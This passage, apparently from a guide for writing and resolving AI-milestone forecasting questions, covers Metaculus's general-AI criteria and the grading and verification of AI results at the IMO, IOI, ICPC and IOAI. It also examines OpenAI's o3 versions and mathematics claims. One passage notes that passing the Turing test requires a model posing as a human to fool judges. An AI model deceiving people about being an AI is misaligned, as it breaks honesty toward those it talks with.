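
The collection of solutions is a borderline case, though it is closer to a textbook than to a component of the system. It contains only mathematics, but the model would work in the same way with a collection of chemistry papers, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine works only on geometry.

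DeepMind's model looks more specialised than OpenAI's partly because DeepMind said more about it. If a question rules out targeted training, DeepMind's result fails, based on the company's own description. A resolver should not pass OpenAI's result just because OpenAI was less specific. Whether it meets the condition is unproven until OpenAI says what the training data contained.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

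One of the best-known attempts to define generality for a forecasting question is on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the question in January 2020. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in a typed conversation
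- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes some common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

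The word "unified" excludes a bundle of separate programs. According to Metaculus, the system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. A judge could interrupt the game and ask what the character is holding and where it is going next. Four separate programs behind one menu would fail because the program that answers questions would have no access to the game that another program is playing.

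A developer could make a slightly better bundle that would pass in conversation by sending the game's screen and a log of recent moves to a language model. The model would describe the play fluently even though another program was choosing every move. Metaculus says the system must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", so the bundle should still fail. But the conversation would not reveal the separate programs, so the judge would have to inspect the software to find them.

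A developer could also train one large network on exactly these four tasks. It would have a single set of weights and could probably explain its answers, but the training might not improve it at anything else. Metaculus asks for a system "applicable to many problems", which arguably excludes this network, but it doesn't say how many problems or how to test them. It is also unclear whether a language model that calls a game-playing program as a tool is one system or two.

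The SAT condition is precise but hard to check. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and the developer may not know how many. Applied strictly, the limit could exclude models that can do mathematics far harder than the SAT's. There is no similar limit on walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge*, although training on one gives a model much of the information that the 100 hours of play are meant to teach.

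*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that only the Atari game remained. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Even if all three claims are right, they involve three different models, so they don't meet the requirement for a single system. A newer model could probably match all three results, but somebody has to demonstrate it, or its developers have to make what Metaculus calls a "confident credible statement" that it can.

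The Turing test may not be settled either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, considers it the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only adversarial one. The judges are trying to identify the program, and a model that admits to being an AI fails however capable it is. A developer would have to instruct or train the model to pose as a person, which is a kind of specialisation.

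If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This lets the question be resolved, but forecasters have to guess how the three voters will interpret "unified".

The Metaculus community's median forecast was 17 October 2027 in October 2025, 23 June 2028 in June 2026 and 3 September 2027 in October 2026. It moved eight months later and then more than nine months earlier while AI systems were improving quickly, so forecasters were probably uncertain about the criteria as well as the technology. The October 2026 forecast included about 1,800 forecasters and ranged from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The range starts in the past because the judges could later decide that an existing system had already met the conditions, and the question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the qualifying system and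 its capabilities.

### Training on a benchmark's public examples

The limit of ten SAT exams addresses a common problem. Many benchmarks publish sample tasks but keep the scored ones private, so a developer can train on the samples without seeing the test. OpenAI did this with o3 before the 2024 ARC-AGI-1 runs. It told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, but gave no further details.

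Those examples could teach o3 what kinds of rules the puzzle designers like, such as filling shapes or continuing patterns, and how a grid looks as text. They could not give it the answers, since every ARC task has its own hidden rule. A person seeing the puzzles for the first time hasn't practised on examples, although they do have a lifetime of looking at shapes.

ARC Prize nevertheless described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. It acknowledged that it had not tested a version without ARC training, so nobody could say how much of the score came from that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, so testing the released model would not answer the question.

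ARC Prize's early tests of ARC-AGI-2 suggested that o3 might score under 30% even with high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%. This suggests, but only weakly, that o3's skill did not extend far beyond ARC-AGI-1, because the designers made the new tasks harder for AI.

Training on public examples makes o3's result targeted, but it does not make o3 a specialised system like AlphaGeometry 2. A model trained on grid puzzles can still do mathematics and write code, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 was built only to do geometry. Its team generated the training data from random diagrams and deliberately left out problems written by people, so they had good reason to say that it had not memorised olympiad solutions. A rule against training on the test's own examples would therefore exclude o3 but could still admit AlphaGeometry 2.

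A benchmark's organisers may publish a training set for entrants to use. In that case, o3's result should count if the question is only about the score, but not if the question is whether an AI can solve unfamiliar puzzles without preparation. To apply a no-preparation condition to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, a judge would have to ask OpenAI whether the model had practised on the public games.

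### When to count a narrow feat

If a forecaster wants to know whether machines can do a particular job, a specialised system counts as much as a general one. Someone who sets geometry problems for an online contest, for instance, needs to know whether entrants could get the answers from software. AlphaGeometry 2 is as relevant to that question as a general model would be, even though it can't write an essay. Excluding it would lead the problem setter to underestimate the risk.

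Other forecasters treat a milestone as a sign of what AI will do next in other fields, and a narrow feat can badly mislead them. Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems, while OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none. Anyone who had inferred the abilities of general models from AlphaGeometry 2's score would have greatly overestimated them at the time.

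A specialised system's success is weak evidence of when a general system will match it, because the delay varies widely. In olympiad geometry, Gemini Deep Think solved the 2025 problem in ordinary prose a year after AlphaGeometry 2 solved the previous one. But the specialised program PokeBotBad had finished Pokémon Red faster than any human by February 2017, and Gemini did not finish the nearly identical Pokémon Blue until May 2025, more than eight years later.

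The drafter should therefore choose wording that fits the purpose of the question.

| What the forecaster wants to know | Wording that serves it | Would AlphaGeometry 2 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Can software do this task? | "Any automated system, including one built only for this task" | Yes |
| Can a broadly capable AI do it? | "A single model that, with the same weights, also scores at least X on [a named test in another field]" | No |
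| Can an AI do it without preparation? | "The developer states that it did not train the system on this benchmark's examples or on tasks made to resemble them" | No, for olympiad geometry |
| Can an AI do it without hand-built expertise? | "No component that works in only one field; general tools such as a code interpreter are allowed" | No |

The second wording is usually the easiest to enforce, because a judge can ask for the other test's result without seeing the training data. The developer must run both tests on the same version, so that they can't use a specialised copy for one and the ordinary model for the other. Enforcing the condition on training depends almost entirely on the developer's honesty and record-keeping, so a drafter who uses that condition should say what happens if the developer doesn't answer questions about training.

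"General-purpose AI" is poor wording without a definition, because DeepMind's 2025 model could pass or fail depending on which meaning the resolver picks. If the question says only "an AI", a specialised system should count.

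## Finding out who graded the result

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). DeepMind's score was organizer-certified, meaning that contest officials, in this case IMO coordinators, graded it under an arrangement the contest had approved. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its proofs, so its score was self-graded, a term that includes grading by outside experts if the developer chooses them.

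A self-graded score may well be right. By this definition, DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 were self-graded, because Gowers and Myers marked the proofs for the company. Silver started at 22 points that year, so the medal would have been wrong only if they had given at least seven points too many. In 2025 gold started at 35, which was the score both companies reported. People argued so much about who did the marking because one lost point would have turned either company's gold into silver.

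### How coordinators mark a script

Coordinators write the marking scheme before they see any student's work. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, described how his team did this for a problem about finding a strategy with the fewest moves. Every coordinator first tried to solve the problem. They then met to discuss the possible solutions, and took nearly a whole day to write the first draft of the scheme. Chen says that working without student papers is usually one of the hardest parts of the job. His team had an easier time than most because it could describe every strategy that achieves the minimum, and most correct solutions were close to the official one.

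The scheme sets how many points to award for partial progress and deduct for common omissions. Suppose a proof handles every case except one that takes two lines to prove. Experienced markers who are all good mathematicians might treat the gap differently. One might ignore it, another might deduct a point, and a third might decide that the missing case was the real difficulty and deduct four. The scheme exists so that every student with that gap loses the same number of points.

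No marking scheme covers everything, so coordinators also talk to each other and to the problem captain, who oversees the marking of their problem. They can compare hundreds of scripts to check that they have treated similar gaps alike.

A former medallist working for a company usually has one script per problem and no access to the confidential marking scheme. They can recognise a complete and correct proof, which deserves seven points under any sensible scheme, but they can't tell how many points an incomplete proof would earn. ByteDance's official score in 2025 included two points for an unfinished solution to Problem 1, which an outsider could only have guessed.

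Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's olympiad project, argued on X that nobody can claim a medal unless the work is marked under the official guidelines, since losing one point would lower the result from gold to silver. He was criticising a competitor, but the arithmetic supports his concern. If each of five apparently perfect proofs had an independent 5% chance of losing a point that outside graders had overlooked, the chance of losing at least one point would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

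OpenAI's best answer is that it published the proofs, so anyone can look for the missing point. Outside readers who read some of the proofs found complete arguments in strange prose. Their reading does not reproduce the official marking, but it makes a large error unlikely. A resolver who needs more certainty could pay two former coordinators to mark the proofs without knowing who wrote them. The proofs should preferably be mixed with students' solutions to the same problems.

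### The July 2025 dispute

Students sat the 2025 IMO papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. Several AI companies wanted the IMO to mark their systems' work, but according to one coordinator, no formal agreement or regulations governed their participation. The same coordinator described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot, presumably so the companies could publish quickly.

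The coordinator considered this very different from normal marking, because someone who reads a proof at a party has no team leader to hear from and no colleagues to compare marks with. Nobody had explained what official certification would involve. It was unclear, for example, whether a company would have to accept the publication of a zero on a problem, as students do.

On Saturday 19 July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on X that the company's model had reached gold level. He said three former medallists had graded each proof independently and that OpenAI finalised the scores after the graders agreed unanimously. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*, which cites Reuters for the grading, adds that OpenAI did not officially participate in the competition.

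DeepMind published its result on Monday 21 July. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company belonged to "an inaugural cohort" whose results IMO coordinators had graded and certified using the same criteria as for students. Their announcement quotes IMO president Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

The accounts conflict on when companies were free to publish. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July. Harmonic said publicly that it had received that request, and it waited. Noam Brown said a member of the IMO's board had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the board had originally asked every laboratory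 to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had been recognised. He said DeepMind had since obtained permission to publish.

These accounts are compatible if the organisers gave the later date only to companies whose scripts they were handling, then released DeepMind from it. Brown also said that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined, but never to one in ordinary language. The timing may have been discourteous to the students, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs earned 35 points.

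A more important disagreement was over the words "officially graded". *IMO 2025*, published the day after DeepMind's announcement, called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best". Its author argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse.

Dolinar's statement is strong evidence against the broadest version of that criticism. He confirmed DeepMind's score as president of the organisation, so the company was not relying on a coordinator's opinion at a party. But his statement gives no details of how many people read each proof or how they settled doubtful points. DeepMind says the coordinators used the same criteria as they did for students, but they could have done so without following the same procedure.

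If a question requires the IMO to confirm a gold-level score, it should resolve yes on DeepMind's result. If it requires the full procedure that students go through, DeepMind's result has not been shown to qualify. OpenAI's result meets neither requirement, but it can still count if the question is only whether the proofs deserve a gold-level score and the resolver is satisfied with the marking.

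Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that both companies said their models had "won gold medals". Neither company received a medal, because only students can. A resolver will usually have to read "wins gold" as a gold-level score, but a drafter can avoid a dispute by stating how many points are required and who must award them.

### What certification leaves open

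If a company's engineers had secretly written the five proofs themselves, the coordinators would have read the same pages and given them the same 35 points. A marker can judge only the script, which doesn't reliably show who wrote it or how much time and money went into it.

The 2025 warning from the IMO's Dolinar about the companies' methods covered how much computation they used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* repeated the warning about compute and human involvement.

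So the certificate confirms the score, but evidence for the other conditions, such as DeepMind's running time, has to come from the developer. ByteDance had until 18 July, two days after the second exam paper, to submit its proofs. If DeepMind had the same deadline, submitting its scripts on time could show only that the work took days rather than weeks.

Certification is still useful because it removes the developer's influence over the marking, which matters most for partial solutions and scores near a cut-off. It also gives the resolver a named official to ask. But if a question includes the phrase "under contest conditions", the resolver needs the logs and transcripts even with an official score of 35.

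### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, where seven of the 666 contestants scored 42. Two Chinese companies then announced the same score, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, for its model dots-note-3.0.

The companies received the problems only after the students' exam. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says Xiaohongshu stated that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. The company claimed the first perfect score by any large language model under the IMO's official judging process.

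Xiaohongshu said the ban covered hints, edits to the answers and choosing among several solutions the system had produced, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), an Arabic report on the two systems. As described, the rule would still let the system generate many proofs and choose one itself. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that the companies had not published the details needed to compare their computing resources or number of attempts.

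The public learned of these conditions from the entrants. Xiaohongshu did not mention an observer when it described the rules. If nobody monitored the ban, compliance depended on the entrants' honesty. The problems were also released late. Contestants and coaches usually discuss an olympiad's problems online within hours of the exam, so a system with internet access might have found a solution instead of working one out. A resolver should ask whether the companies' systems were offline and when each received the problems.

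The marking matters less for gold than it did a year earlier. The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29, so a reported 42 would still have earned gold even if the marker had been 13 points too generous. A claim of a perfect score, however, would be wrong if the marker had been too generous by a single point. A question that requires an officially graded 42 should resolve yes if the IMO confirms either score. If the only evidence is a company's press release, the resolver should write to the IMO before ruling, because this condition is unusually easy to check.

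Deedy Das's perfect scores that month don't meet the condition because Claude-based agents awarded them, although Jurnalul noted that much of the international press treated them as equivalent to Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's. One of Das's four systems was Claude Fable 5, so the agents were grading a closely related model, and models trained in similar ways may overlook the same mistakes. Das's scores are useful as a preliminary check, but someone would need to read the proofs before any money was paid.

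### Programming contests and the automatic judge

A programming contest avoids most arguments about marking because a server scores each program on tests the organisers prepared in advance. The score depends only on those tests, so a program can get full marks even if its code is inelegant or would fail on an input the organisers didn't think of.

An outsider who has the tests and the same settings can therefore reproduce the marks exactly. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, says it built a benchmark from the informatics olympiad (IOI) partly because the grading is standardised and automatic. It contrasts the IOI with the mathematical olympiad, where AI companies reportedly sought quick validation during the event.

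Like a human marker's grade, the automatic judge's result doesn't show who wrote the program. The judge's server can record how many submissions there were and when each arrived, which gives some evidence about two of the conditions. How much evidence this gives depends on whether the developer used the contest's server or ran the tests on its own computers.

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI through the contest's own online AI track, whereas it chose the graders for its result in mathematics. Its system outscored all but five of the students and, according to Sheryl Hsu's account in The Decoder, every other AI entrant. The strongest model in the ensemble was the one that had reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad a few weeks earlier. OpenAI itself supplied the description of how the models worked together.

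The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the equivalent for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours. The 2025 World Finals, held in Baku in September, had twelve problems, and the best human team solved eleven. OpenAI said its system solved all twelve within the same five hours in an on-site AI track, and submitted its programs to the finals' judging system alongside the students'. The system received the problems in the same PDF as the teams. By OpenAI's account, eleven solutions were right on the first submission, and the hardest problem took nine.

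Human teams may also resubmit, so the nine attempts did not break a rule. Each rejected program adds 20 minutes to a team's penalty time if the team eventually solves the problem. Eight rejections would add 160 minutes, but ICPC ranks teams by problems solved first and uses the time only to separate ties, so a team with twelve solutions would still rank above one with eleven. OpenAI said that GPT-5 produced eleven of the solutions, and that an unreleased model solved the last problem and chose which programs to submit.

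Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the twelve problems, enough to have placed second. It took part remotely, starting ten minutes after the students, and Google said it followed ICPC rules under the organisers' guidance. Both results therefore had more official involvement than OpenAI's olympiad score. But "supervised by ICPC" could mean that officials watched the whole run or only that they received the submissions. If a question bans human help, the resolver would have to ask ICPC which it was.

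A result from the 2026 IOI shows how far systems have come since, and why participation needs a definition. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12 and the best student scored 498.27. The system was evaluated during the contest, under what Ginsburg describes as the same time, internet and submission limits as the students.

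Running the system during the contest is valuable because the problems can't have been in its training data, and developers can't adjust the system after seeing how it did on the test. But a developer can run a system during a contest without entering it in the contest. If a question asks for an official IOI result, the resolver should find out whether the contest's own server scored the programs. The system was also built specifically for the competition, so it would fail a condition that rules out targeted preparation, even if its automatic score is beyond dispute.

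The table shows who marked each of these results and whose account a resolver has to rely on for the conditions.

| Result | Who or what marked it | Main source for the conditions of the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 mathematical olympiad | Three medallists whom OpenAI chose | OpenAI |
| DeepMind, 2025 mathematical olympiad | IMO coordinators | DeepMind |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 mathematical olympiad | The IMO's organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account | Mainly Xiaohongshu |
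| Das's four systems, 2026 mathematical olympiad | Agents based on Claude | Das |
| OpenAI, 2025 IOI | Automatic judge, in the contest's online track | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2025 ICPC World Finals | The finals' automatic judge, in an on-site track | OpenAI |
| Google, 2025 ICPC World Finals | Automatic judging under ICPC rules | Google |
| Nemotron system, 2026 IOI | Automatic scoring, with official supervision unproven | Ginsburg |

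The marking has become more independent since OpenAI's first announcement, but the right-hand column has hardly changed. Contest organizers who want to fix this have to collect evidence about the run as well as the answers.

### The AI Models Track

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest in which school students build machine-learning systems, tried to do that in 2026. It held its student competition in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August and opened a separate AI Models Track. The track's written rules address most of the points that caused trouble at the mathematical olympiad.

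Entrants receive the same tasks as the students at the start of each student round, with three tasks on each of two days. Romania Insider's *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (2026) describes some of them: putting shuffled pieces of a recorded conversation back in order, predicting a robot's next action from its surroundings and an instruction, and finding where a text switches from human to machine writing. Because the tasks are new and the students are working on them at the same time, a system is much less likely to find a finished solution online.

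Each system has six hours per day and up to 50 submissions per task. It submits code to Kaggle, which runs every entry on the same hardware with one graphics chip and calculates the score. But the AI system itself runs on its owner's machines, with no limit on their number or cost, so a wealthy company could run thousands of agents for six hours and submit their best 50 programs.

The organisers don't cap that spending, but they expect each organisation to publish its dollar cost, its input and output tokens and how long its solutions took. Entrants must also declare internet access, search tools, code execution, multiple agents, private tools and any human-written prompts or scaffolding. The organisers intend to use the efficiency figures to help separate entries that tie on quality. If the figures are accurate, a resolver could use them to apply a cost limit that the contest does not impose.

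Under the rules in IOAI's *AI Model Track*, the contest's web page for entrants, the organisers supply the starting prompt and a second prompt for a system that stops by itself. Operators may start the run, watch the output and restart a service that fails. They may not solve, correct, debug or edit anything, and the AI must submit its own code. Because the wording of the prompts is fixed, operators can't add a hint when they ask a stopped system to continue, but they still decide when it needs the second prompt.

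An organisation can't withdraw a system after it has taken part. Once it sees its percentile scores, it has 48 hours to choose whether to appear on the leaderboard under its own name or a pseudonym. A pseudonymous entry can't win a medal. Readers can therefore see how many entrants did badly, though they may not learn which ones.

For verification, the organisation hands over records of both sessions, which only the jury members assigned to the check may see. The records contain the model's timestamped inputs and outputs, tool calls, the work of any subagents and the system prompts. This is a sensible compromise for a company that doesn't want to publish its methods, and the jury can compare the timestamps with the submissions Kaggle received. But the organisation supplies the records from its own computers after the event.

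The strictest condition in the rules limits awards to open-weight and publicly accessible models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. An organisation may enter one internal model, which IOAI ranks for reference but gives no award. The web page for entrants lists named entries with verified scores as eligible and does not repeat this exclusion. However, it links to the rules document as the official rules, so a resolver should follow that document and deny an award to a private model even if its records look convincing. OpenAI's and DeepMind's unreleased olympiad models of 2025 would have been ineligible under the same condition.

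Entrants have some influence over the judging. Each organisation may nominate one representative to the track's jury, subject to approval, and an additional model costs €25,000 to enter. Under the published rules, representatives may only raise questions, give feedback and propose decisions, while IOAI's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. Even with these limits, the jury should keep representatives away from the records of their own company and its rivals.

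IOAI also ranks the AI entries only against each other, so a medal from this track isn't equivalent to a student's medal. Each task's scores are adjusted relative to the best AI score. If the best system earned 40 points out of 100 on a task and another earned 30, the second would get three quarters of the top mark, whether the students had averaged 20 or 90. A company could therefore truthfully announce "gold at the AI olympiad" with a system that wouldn't have won any medal among the students. IOAI releases only percentiles for the individual systems and reserves any comparison with students for itself.

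Under the rules, participation or ranking also does not certify a model. This fits the jury's checks, which concern one set of results over two days. A question requiring "certification by IOAI" might therefore be impossible to satisfy, while one requiring "an award in IOAI's AI Models Track" has a clear answer.

Under the timetable in the rules, the awards were due around 21 September 2026. The web page gave the jury longer, up to four weeks after each organisation had submitted its records. No ranking or list of medallists had come to light by early October. A question about who won the track should therefore stay open until IOAI publishes one, even if a company reports its own percentile.

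## Checking whether outsiders can use or rerun the system

The AI Models Track gives awards only to models whose results the jury can reproduce. Most milestone claims come with much less access. Before relying on a claim, a resolver should find out how much of the system outsiders can access, because that determines which conditions anyone other than the developer could have checked.

### Five levels of access

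| Access | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced only | What the developer claimed, and when | Everything else |
| Outputs published | Whether the proofs or programs are correct | Time, cost, attempts and human help |
| Tested by a chosen third party | The score, and usually the time and cost of that test | Training data, and results on other tests |
| Open to paying users | Scores on new problems, price, speed and breadth | Whether this is the version that achieved the feat |
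| Downloadable weights | The same things, on a copy that never changes | Training data, and what happened in the original run |

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company did not say which problems, so mathematicians had nothing to check until it published proofs in October.

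Publishing a system's output can change how outsiders judge a claim about it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that five physicists were deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, which nobody else could read. In November they released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, then argued that the code proves only a weak form of existence that the official description of the Millennium Prize problem specifically excludes. Whether or not this criticism is right, outsiders could not have made it from the announcement alone.

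A chosen third party can measure more, but on terms the developer has accepted. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3 at two compute levels that OpenAI had specified. ARC Prize could count the tokens and time the answers, but it depended on OpenAI for information about o3's training.

Paying users of an AI system can choose which problems to give it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's internal model with Meta's Muse Spark, which helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Other mathematicians can try Muse Spark, but they would need the original prompts to repeat the result.

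Only downloadable weights protect outsiders from the developer changing the model without notice, but they don't show how many times the developer ran the model before announcing a success.

### What became of the 2025 olympiad models

OpenAI published its olympiad model's proofs in July 2025 but did not release the model. In the thread that Willison reproduces, Alexander Wei called it an experimental research model and said OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability "for several months". The critic Gary Marcus asked about the model's design, training data and cost per problem, none of which can be determined from the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* noted that OpenAI had kept those details private.

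GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, was a different model. It averaged 16 points when MathArena tested it on the same olympiad, below the bronze cutoff. OpenAI used the olympiad model again that summer at the informatics olympiad, still without releasing it. No known announcement identifies any later product as that model.

OpenAI has since released models that appear at least as strong as its July 2025 model. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 42 on the 2026 problems in Deedy Das's runs, although Claude-based agents did the marking. If the question is whether the public can use an OpenAI model with gold-level ability, it could therefore resolve yes after such a run is properly marked. If the question is whether OpenAI released the July 2025 model itself, the evidence doesn't support a yes.

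Google DeepMind was more specific, saying in July 2025 that it would give a version of its gold-level model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before offering it to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. On 1 August, Google gave the gold-level version to a small group of mathematicians and academics and began selling subscribers a faster variation, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google said that the gold-level version took hours on hard problems and that the faster one reached only bronze level on the 2025 olympiad in internal tests.

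At that year's cut-offs, bronze meant 19 to 27 points, so the product could have scored up to 16 points less than the certified model. A subscriber who failed to reproduce the gold result would therefore have learned nothing about whether the original was genuine. The mathematicians could have tested the certified model, but Google had chosen them. In February 2026, Google said that an updated Deep Think for subscribers had reached gold level on the 2025 problems. The solutions had been public for about seven months by then, so this was weaker evidence of ability than a result from the week of the contest.

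### The two versions of o3

Google at least told customers they were getting a different version. OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models, the preview that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 and the model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The scores below are for the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the newer scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

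| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High compute | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High reasoning | No reliable score |

The preview's compute settings don't correspond to the released model's, even where both are called "low". OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released product could not use as much test-time compute as the preview. But the released model didn't come close to the preview's 75.7% at any setting with a usable score. At medium, it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

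At high reasoning, the model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, or about 30. Its score would be 30% if the missing answers counted as failures. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more likely to be right, so reporting 82% would have exaggerated the model's ability.

The released o3 could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, whereas it had trained the preview on most of the public training set. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the lack of direct ARC training and how much from the smaller model or budget.

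The preview's 75.7% still counts for a question about any AI. If the question required a score of 75% from a model that customers could use, o3 did not qualify, based on the April scores. A question about "o3" with no version date has no clear answer after April, so a drafter should name a dated version.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, with weights that anyone can download. The paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) claims complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, enough for gold, and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam. DeepSeek also published the model's proofs. The IMO did not certify the olympiad score.

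The model learned to criticise proofs as well as write them. In the setting that uses the most compute, the system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before it revises anything. It then improves the best proofs and repeats the process. Because the weights are public, a laboratory with enough chips could follow this procedure, record the time and cost, and count how often it fails.

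However, there is no known independent rerun of the full olympiad test. DeepSeek's gold-level claim is easier to check than OpenAI's or DeepMind's because the model's weights are open, but until someone reruns the test, the only score is DeepSeek's own. Even a rerun could not rule out that the model had been trained on solutions, since the 2025 problems had been public for four months when it was released and its training data can't be determined from the weights. Testing the same weights on the 2026 problems would avoid this difficulty.

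### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that outsiders could not use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that a family may include alternative proofs or consequences of the same discovery. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

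Readers found errors without needing the model. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after the discovery of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, a share that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reported in late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the results without Lean proofs could contain serious errors.

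The amount of compute used is harder to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. If this average covers only published results, it leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems used three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The true figure could be higher or lower, but outsiders can't calculate it without the records of the failed attempts.

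OpenAI disclosed more in its October release than it had in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said each of those ten results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. The October release gives the approximate number of problems attempted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved ones too, so that others can see what the model couldn't do.

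Human help is also hard to rule out. OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure, but it lists exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited for readability. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Without them, a judge can't tell whether any contained a hint. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model and the compute used.

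The origin of some problems is uncertain. Several mathematicians found some of them so specific that they suspected the model had posed them itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. This would matter for a question about "long-standing open problems", because a problem the model invented has no history of failed attempts. The resolver should look for an earlier publication that states each problem being counted.

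### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, the same unreleased model had produced OpenAI's most famous mathematical result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, both written out and formalized in Lean.

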